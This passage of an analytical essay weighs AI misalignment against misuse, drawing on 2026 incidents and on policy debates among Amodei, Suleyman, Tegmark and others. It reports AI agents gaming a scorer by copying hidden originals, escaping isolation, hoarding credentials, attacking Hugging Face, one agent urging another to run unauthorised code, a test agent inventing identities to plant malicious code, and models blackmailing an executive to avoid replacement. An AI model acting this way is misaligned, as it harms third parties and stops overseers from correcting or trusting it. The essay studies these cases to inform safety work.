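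OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, during training. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated it connected the activity to the test and the message board but saw no need to stop the run. In early July staff discovered that agents had taken over the software store. The staff repaired the store, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

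### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

A smaller incident followed almost at once, from 25 to 28 July, when agents in a hacking test at the AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations. The institute ran the test 122 times and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts alone don't show how much more prone Mythos 5 is to such behaviour, because the institute may have run the test more often with one model than the other.

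In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to get the code approved. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. Other agents sent people malicious files, or left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. According to the technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

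The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so they didn't break out of anything. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because a genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

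In its technical report, OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, all at once. But in the British test, which a different organisation ran two weeks later, another company's model also took harmful actions that nobody had requested. Such conduct is evidently less unusual than OpenAI suggested, at least in hacking tests with the safeguards off. The two incidents are much weaker evidence about agents that book flights or edit spreadsheets.

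### Aims that nobody can inspect

Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", because nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell how the model will behave. They compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its character from its DNA. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a system a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

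The book uses evolution to argue that training will not give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, yet their descendants crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a system that developers reward for being helpful might learn some other aim, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress, try clever test cases and make changes. It also had no companies that needed to sell a useful product and obey the law. This is a good objection to the analogy, and it also shows why no one can use the record of natural selection to estimate how likely a modern company is to fail.

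OpenAI's investigation shows that having engineers isn't enough if they don't notice the problem. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training run, as did probing of the surrounding systems. OpenAI recognised the pattern only after the attack, when it reviewed its records with monitoring tools it had improved in response.

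The habits also persisted after OpenAI wiped the original message board while repairing the software store. The research model had been trained while that board was in use, and on 8 July, a day after tests resumed, its agents built a new one.

But a habit is not a lasting goal, which researchers could show only by finding an aim that the model pursued across unrelated tasks and protected when someone tried to train it away. The book predicts that superintelligence will pursue "strange alien purposes", whereas the agents' main purpose was to pass the test, which is very similar to what training had rewarded. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The evidence therefore supports the claim that training can produce conduct nobody wanted, but leaves open whether it produces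 the kind of aims that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with the wrong aims would resist people because resisting would help it achieve those aims. A chess program defends its queen because players who lose their queen tend to lose the game, even though the program has no feelings about her. In their view, training for success produces this kind of "wanting" in general. Money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for nearly any aim, and a system that someone has switched off or retrained will usually achieve less of whatever it was pursuing.

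In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said he wasn't in the camp that expects a model to get "out of the box", deceive people, persuade them to provide more resources and change its own goals. He called this view "anthropomorphism", the wrong metaphor and a distraction.

He was right to be wary of the metaphor. The agents' chains of thought can sound like excited hackers talking, with exclamations such as "OH MY GOD!" and earnest discussions of sacrifice, but a model trained on human writing can produce such phrases whatever is going on inside it. When Wijk and colleagues write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, this is best read as shorthand for text in the agents' reasoning that matched their later actions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously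 mapping out what it could do.

The argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings or malice, though, and everything on Suleyman's list has now happened at least partly. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They tried to deceive an automated scorer, and an agent in the British tests tried to deceive a person. Some agents asked the owners of restricted datasets on Hugging Face for access, and a few got it. OpenAI also names agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the attack. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

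Suleyman was talking about the chatbots of 2023, which could do little on their own, and he said he would step back from work on autonomy when the time came. His objection was reasonable then, but it is hard to defend for the agents of 2026, because people can describe what these systems did without attributing human qualities to them.

The evidence that AI agents seek resources is stronger than the evidence that they resist correction. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own task and were collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group.

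The evidence on self-preservation was quite different. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. This conflicts with stories in which a machine is afraid to die, but it fits the chess example, since a player will give up even the queen to win. An agent has little reason to protect itself if others can carry on its aim, so its willingness to be shut down would not show that its aims are harmless.

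The best-known experiments on self-preservation come from Anthropic. Its *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email on their own. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

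These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an office. The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few options other than failure or harm, and made the compromising information easy to find. They said they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment does show that a threat of replacement can lead a model to choose a harmful act that nobody suggested. In the 2026 incidents, models committed harmful acts on real computers, but mainly to pass a test.

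### What tests can miss

Even if the tests resemble real use, a clean result rules out less than one might think. If a system misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* tests reveal nothing is

(1 − p)^n

If a system misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without misbehaving falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, a developer can therefore be fairly confident only that the system misbehaves in fewer than 3 runs per 1,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 incidents in a million runs.

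The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way inside and outside tests. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of cases when it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent when it said the scenario was a test.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied covert actions in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In a covert action, a model hides or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

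That is a large improvement, and it is evidence that training can reduce deception. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear in real use, and how much is hard to estimate.

In July 2026, by contrast, the tests produced worse behaviour than OpenAI would expect from its products. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and settings it uses in its products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during the same test. This is one of the better reasons to think the incident exaggerates the danger to customers. It is less reassuring where agents can communicate. After one agent found the Hugging Face login details, hundreds were soon exploiting the access, so even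 if a hundred times fewer agents were willing to look for a way in, the damage might not fall by as much.

Kraus suggests having cheap, fast models watch more powerful ones by reading their internal notes, messages and outputs. The Hugging Face incident supports this. The agents stated their plans openly in their chains of thought, and OpenAI found that a reviewing model it already uses in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it tested. The research environment had no such reviewer. Anyone who argued in 2025 that developers could not see misconduct coming was too pessimistic about agents like these.

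However, these agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident therefore doesn't show whether monitoring would catch a system that was trying to hide its reasoning from people.

The investigation also illustrated Cotra's dilemma. Reading all the transcripts would have taken the three researchers far longer than six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity they were investigating. Platformer quotes them as saying they can't rule out that the model lied to them. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have.

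### The pressure to go ahead

Scher and colleagues describe AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each expects that if it stops, the others will still build superintelligence. Suleyman made the same point in defence of his own company. He told Wiblin that "overwhelming incentives" drive the creation of these models and that others would be no less likely to build them if he stayed out, so he concluded that he should build them safely. If he is right about the incentives, they also affect people who are less careful.

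Kraus's third open question is how society would respond. The book tells a story about Sable, an AI system clever enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics. Its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it without question, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible. He expects job losses, scams and other visible trouble to alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, and he expects governments to respond.

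The July incident gives some support to each side. OpenAI's staff saw agents doing forbidden things and let the test continue, much as the makers of Sable might have done. The test was also ordinary research, which shows that a danger can arise before anyone decides to release a model. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed the incident, invited outside investigators, locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs, none of which Sable's makers do. Even a company that responds well to a visible failure can be in trouble if the failure is hard to see, and the Hugging Face attack became visible partly because 700 agents generated so much activity.

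### Whether people could recover

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, even on an unprecedented scale. They consider misaligned superintelligence worse because it could permanently take power from people, and might kill them deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict with a superintelligence to be as one-sided as a battle between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. It could think faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody had imagined.

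Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. Sable's plan requires it to steal its own weights and get into biology laboratories, and better security could prevent both. Even a very intelligent system might be slow to invent new weapons, because experiments take time. It would also face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help stop it.

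The hope that AI agents will keep one another in check looks weaker than it did when Kraus wrote in December 2025. OpenAI's agents were separate, had different tasks and were never supposed to meet. When they did, nearly all of them cooperated against the rules, although they got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and the largest experiments failed. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so agents from rival companies might be less inclined to cooperate. Still, the incident is another reason not to have copies of one model supervise one another.

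Better security was a reasonably effective answer once people used it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their login details had stopped working. At least one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. OpenAI stopped the test runs within about a day of the alert on 19 July. Its agents had caused serious harm and gone unnoticed for days, but people could still stop them, so this was misalignment without a lasting loss of control.

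Cotra wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 471*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. She had in mind a takeover that begins with the AI company itself, which would need a step like the agents' access to OpenAI's research cluster. Her figure isn't a probability, and the rest of the way may be much harder. The agents would also have needed an aim that outlasted the test and a way to keep running after OpenAI tried to stop them.

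The recovery is more reassuring if later systems will resemble current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI system people can test safely differs in kind from one that could kill them, so relying on earlier successes is like testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus sees no reason to expect such a sharp difference. If capabilities grow in smaller steps, developers can use each generation to make the next one safer, and they will learn from incidents like this one while the damage is still repairable. But they have to learn quickly. OpenAI took almost two months after the first sightings of a message board to understand what its agents were doing, and by METR's measurements, the length of task that the leading models can complete has recently been doubling every three or four months.

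## Executives and statesmen who give loss of control equal or greater weight

By September 2026 some heads of AI companies had decided that they were not learning quickly enough, and said that progress should slow down. One was Dario Amodei, who had written in January that the idea of substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". The claim that establishment authors neglect misalignment does not describe well what Suleyman and Amodei have written since November 2025. It was fairly accurate in 2023, when Suleyman was describing misalignment as a problem ten years away, though there were exceptions even then, including a statement by 28 countries and the European Union.

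### Two official texts of 2023

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that attended, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They named two possible sources of serious danger in the most advanced models, "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and linked the second to whether a system does what people intend. They didn't rank either above the other, and they asked developers to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

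They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A concern about cybersecurity can cover misalignment as well as misuse, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to. In 2023, however, most people would have thought of both fields as examples of misuse and pictured a criminal using a chatbot.

The declaration's wording was mild. In the discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader gave it "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. Its phrase "issues of control" could also describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction. And since 29 parties had to accept the text, the equal treatment of misuse and control may show only that none of them objected to either. The British government's summaries of the summit's roundtables begin with one on misuse, but that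 order does not necessarily mean misuse was given priority.

Six days before the summit, Sunak had put more emphasis on misuse. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorists and criminals, and last the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that people didn't need to lose sleep over this risk right now, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he also quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

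Sunak therefore ranked loss of control as the least likely danger but the most severe. As a hypothetical example, if terrorists with AI had a 10 percent chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 100,000. A loss of control that killed all 8 billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were only 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with confidence, but the example shows that a danger can be by far the least likely and still deserve as much attention as the others.

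Sunak seems to have accepted this, because he said leaders had to take the risks seriously however unlikely they were. He declined to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". It is now called the AI Security Institute, and its hacking test in July 2026 produced some of the best evidence of misaligned behaviour.

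### Amodei's five risks

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as people. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about.

Oliver Habryka posted the essay on LessWrong, and the timings in the narrated version of his post, *Dario Amodei* (2026), roughly measure how much space each risk gets.

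| Risk | The adviser's worry | Minutes | Minutes on defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | The AI systems have hostile aims and take over | 26 | 12 |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists use obedient systems to kill on a vast scale | 19 | 6 |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or company uses them to dominate everyone else | 19 | 7 |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, or extreme concentration of wealth | 23 | 6 |
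| Indirect effects | Rapid change destabilises society in unforeseen ways | 4 | No separate part |

Amodei discusses autonomy risks first, and they take up 28 percent of what he writes about the five risks. The two kinds of misuse together take up 42 percent, so he treats both autonomy and misuse as serious concerns. But he writes about twice as much on defences against autonomy risks as on defences against any other danger.

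Amodei argues that AI systems could turn on people, and he points out that models have already deceived, schemed and cheated in tests. He disagrees with those who say that developers train AI systems to do as they are told, so worrying about them makes no more sense than worrying that a Roomba will kill someone.

Other people think that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Amodei describes their reasoning as follows: a model trained on many tasks where power is useful will learn to seek power in general, and will keep doing so in the real world. He thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out to be wrong.

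He also has a rival account of training, in which a model first learns many humanlike characters, or *personas*, from a huge amount of human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. Such a model might never work out that it needs power, but it could go wrong in stranger ways. It might learn from science fiction to rebel, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

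His best evidence is an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. After Claude cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without seeing itself as bad.

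Amodei's phrase "bad person" may be too literal, since a model could simply have learned that disobedience and other bad conduct tend to go together in human writing. Either way, few people would have predicted the result or guessed that permission to cheat would fix it. The researchers used real production training environments, which helps answer the complaint that such experiments put models in artificial situations. But they could fix this problem only because they had noticed it. Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of similar traps, and that developers may find some of them too late.

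He doesn't expect AI systems to keep one another in check either, because companies use similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way. If ten systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten were misaligned would be one in ten billion. If they all depended on one method with a 10 percent chance of failing, that chance would be 10 percent.

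Amodei concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability", though he does not give a figure. He does not think it is inevitable, or that first principles show it to be probable.

He proposes four defences:

1. **Training.** Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains values and the reasons for them and contains only a few absolute prohibitions.
2. **Interpretability.** Researchers study what goes on inside a model. They can now identify tens of millions of internal features that correspond to ideas people understand, and they use such methods to look for deception before a release. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that ticks normally but is about to break.
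3. **Monitoring.** Companies watch their models in use and publish the problems they find, so that others know what to look for.
4. **Legislation.** Laws should first require companies to be open about their tests and findings, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. Stricter rules can follow if the evidence gets worse.

Amodei thought Anthropic could train Claude during 2026 so that it "almost never" went against the spirit of its constitution. That looks optimistic after the British test in July, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the harmful actions. Good values should still affect a model's behavior when its safety filters are off.

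The laws he supports also have a gap, because they exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption spares start-ups a burden and adds little risk as long as only rich companies have dangerous models, but a small company can alter a powerful open-weight model that somebody else paid to train.

### The dispute over "doomerism"

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds Amodei's essay good in many respects, especially for readers new to the subject, and a small reason to think better of Anthropic. His main complaint is how it treats people more worried than Amodei. Amodei warns against "doomerism", which for him includes both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He blames sensationalist voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left politicians more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, but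 Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests.

He accuses Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism", of posing as the sensible middle between those who dismiss the danger and those who fear it most. Wrongly dismissing the danger is presumably the worse mistake, because everyone may die. If governments listen to the worried and the fears prove unfounded, people lose some years of economic growth and medical progress.

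Mowshowitz also thinks the term "autonomy risks" sounds "very nice and civilized" and lets readers miss the point. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* put AI itself seizing power first in its list of possible disasters, so the mild label didn't hide the danger from that journalist. The article also reported that Amodei's essay warned against both doomerism and dismissiveness, which is the symmetry Mowshowitz objects to.

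Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about what people worried about loss of control believe. Amodei writes that their argument assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference, because power is as useful for making paperclips, staples and a hundred other things as for making only paperclips.

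Yudkowsky is right about this, but his point doesn't refute Amodei's argument. Power is useful to most people, yet few rob banks to get it, because their character limits what they will do for it. A model's persona might limit it in the same way. Mowshowitz expects such humanlike complexity to disappear as systems become more capable, because he regards it as a way of coping with limitations. Nobody has been able to test that prediction on a system far more capable than people.

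The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. The agents sought access because it was useful for an ordinary goal, and they didn't need a rebellious persona to do so. This is close to the argument that Amodei considered too theoretical. But a few agents refused or held back, which suggests that a model's learned scruples can matter too.

Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if alignment might be very hard unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

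Amodei can fairly be defended, because Anthropic's earlier statement was about its own conduct, while he was now discussing what governments should force on others, including people who think the danger is imaginary. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before coercing people than before restraining oneself. This defence is weaker if the evidence is likely to come from a disaster.

Amodei also argues against the optimists more than the charge of bothsidesism implies. The three objections he answers at greatest length all come from people who think misalignment is a minor or manageable problem, and he calls it absurd to shrug off the danger, as he says many American policymakers do. Still, he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, while Mowshowitz thinks the current path is likely to kill everyone. In January their practical disagreement was over the pace of development,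 where Amodei saw room for only "a slight moderation".

### Suleyman since 2025

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman wanted containment mainly to keep powerful technologies from spreading out of anyone's control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, he uses the word differently, asking how people can contain, meaning "secure and control", a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He also asks how they can align it, which he describes as making it care enough about humans not to harm them.

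He writes that "no person I've encountered has a reassuring answer", and he invites anyone who finds this overly dramatic to rebut it. In 2023 he was encouraged that larger models were proving easier to align. He now thinks people would have to contain and align a superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", because it would keep improving itself.

This is a very demanding standard. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one year is *f*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

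(1 − f)^n

With a 1 percent risk each year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a century. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to keep the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent. The risk could fall over time as people learn, but Suleyman gives no reason to count on that.

He proposes building a more limited kind of superintelligence, with expertise in particular fields and restrictions on its autonomy. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He reports that it solved 85 percent of them, while doctors solved about 20 percent at best. A system that only diagnoses patients needs little access to the outside world, so it has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also write software and spend money.

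Suleyman also wants to build a much more general product, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and cope with daily life. He promises that humanist superintelligence will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". If nobody knows how to align such a system, that promise depends entirely on the limits its developers impose. He admits that less safe systems may develop faster, so a company that keeps to its limits could lose to one that doesn't.

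In January 2026 he said that containment should come before alignment. This makes sense if nobody can be sure what a system's aims are, because a developer who can still shut the system down can correct a mistake. But more capable systems are harder to contain. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent, and they still got out of the environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them.

In the essay, Suleyman still mentions his earlier worries about bad actors and "crazy garage tinkerers", but he no longer treats loss of control as a problem that can wait until the 2030s. The change may benefit Microsoft, but it is also consistent with the conditions he set in 2023 for expecting the danger sooner.

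### Calls to ban superintelligence or slow down

Des Browne, British defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, argued in 2026 for banning superintelligence, whereas Suleyman would build a restricted version and Amodei would build a powerful one more slowly. A ban would stop careful developers as well as careless ones. That makes more sense for someone who thinks that nobody could safely control a superintelligence, or that nobody should have so much power, than for someone who mainly fears terrorists, whom governments could try to thwart by restricting access.

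Amodei's view of the right speed changed over the year. In June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By then he was worried about the gap between the speed of AI and the speed of government, though he hoped to close it by making politics faster.

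In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) lists the risk of losing control of AI systems first, ahead of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He writes that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in prevention was not enough: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had come to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

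Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he was not asking for a moratorium. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access their own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Third, governments would extend the arrangement to other countries, including authoritarian ones. The last step is the most surprising because in January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI and argued that autocracies would carry on whatever democracies did.

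The second step could be illegal without help from governments, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products resembles a cartel. Amodei therefore asked for exemptions from antitrust law, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He also said the situation had changed since 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

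That explains why he didn't call for a slowdown in 2023, but not why he still thought one untenable in January 2026, when he believed that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. The best explanation is that he was following his own rule. He had said that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face provided it. But the rule is risky, because the evidence that persuaded him was a serious intrusion into another company, and a more capable system might have done damage that nobody could repair.

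Several of Amodei's rivals agreed with him that their products were improving too fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had been discussing the same thing for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He linked it to his own company's call for a body to set industry standards.

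They agreed to much less than Amodei had proposed. Altman firmly committed only to outside evaluators, who can report on a company's speed without reducing it. He welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. This shows some willingness to make sacrifices, but a short pause by one company is very different from an agreement that binds all of them.

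Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and Suleyman's boss, backed the evaluators and wanted mechanisms to make the proposal "more than just talk". In the same post he called for using both open-source and closed models to spread AI's benefits faster, so that a handful of companies would not control the technology. These aims are hard to combine, because a company that has published a model's weights can't slow down what other people do with them. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

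Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and which he considers the current winner of the race. His objection would stand even if every executive sincerely feared losing control of AI. Outside evaluators would address part of it if companies let them publish their findings, but the companies would still decide whether to slow down.

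## The objection that the misuse account is incomplete

Dave Karpf's complaint about Amodei's plan concerned who should decide how fast AI develops. Most of the misuse account deals with similar questions, such as whether terrorists can get hold of a powerful model, or whether the United States or China will have the best one. Many safety researchers think the account is incomplete because it relies on the assumption that whoever holds a powerful AI system also controls it. If a superintelligence pursues aims of its own, it matters much less who holds it.

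Nobody can misuse a system unless it does roughly what they want, so the misuse account describes what may happen if alignment works at least fairly well. People who make this objection can still accept that misuse is dangerous. They can also point out that someone who owns a system may not control it. For example, OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had chosen their task, but for days it didn't know what they were doing.

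Some critics go further and argue that the misuse account can do harm. A government that mainly fears coming second has a reason to hurry, and hurrying may make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

### The competition frame and the caution frame

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the two sides of this disagreement in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. People who hold the *competition frame* care most about who builds powerful AI first, and want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries or at companies whose leaders they trust. People who hold the *caution frame* care most about how carefully anyone builds it. They want better relations between the great powers, less money for AI research, and companies that think hard before they publish their work or scale it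 up. Each group may regard the other's preferred measures as dangerous.

Karnofsky considers misaligned AI the worst outcome. The next worst is a world in which rival powers have mastered advanced technology and fight or scramble to expand, perhaps until one dictator permanently rules much of the galaxy. He would prefer that countries negotiate limits in advance, and would most like them to put off irreversible steps while people work out what kind of future they want. He allows that a power that deliberately inflicted suffering could be worse than a misaligned AI.

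This ranking favours caution, and Karnofsky fears that people will overrate competition. But he puts "serious weight on both frames", partly because each can justify measures associated with the other. Someone who fears haste might still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a lead and has time to be careful later.

He thinks the choice depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, whoever builds powerful AI first will probably be able to use it, so it makes sense to care who that is. If it is very hard, a race mostly raises the chance of the worst outcome. Cold Takes cites an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

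### A race that the AI might win

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts, made the objection in a 2023 essay for Time. In a classic arms race, two countries spend a lot on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a country that stops will lose. In theory, one could still pull ahead and win. With AI, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so a country can lose by rushing.

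She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob may sprint anyway, and less carefully. The comparison shows how a runner endangers the people standing still, and how each runner can use the others as an excuse. It leaves out what Bob might do to everyone else once he is rich, which is what people in the competition frame fear most.

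Grace thought that whether slowing down is right depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond. She also warned that a race can look very different to the people in it than to everyone else. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but those companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal.

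Amodei was the obvious person to argue with in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from that October, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the AI supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it, so that eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest. He called this an "entente" and hoped it could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies dominant.

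Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, called the entente a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considered AI a suicide race because he thought companies were closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, which can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people) than to knowing how to control it. He also expected the entente to provoke China into racing, and both sides to cut corners.

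Tegmark pointed out that the entente's supporters agree that AI smarter than people could take over, but predict that they won't lose control of it. The dispute is therefore about how likely they are to lose control. Tegmark challenged anyone with a real plan for controlling AGI to publish it. He argued that it would be odd for a company to keep such a plan secret, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control what it builds.

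Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" instead, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft. A developer of AGI would have to give regulators a numerical safety guarantee, much as jet engine makers have to show that the chance of failure is below 0.0001 percent per hour. Until a developer could do that, AGI could not be sold, and its riskier development would also be barred.

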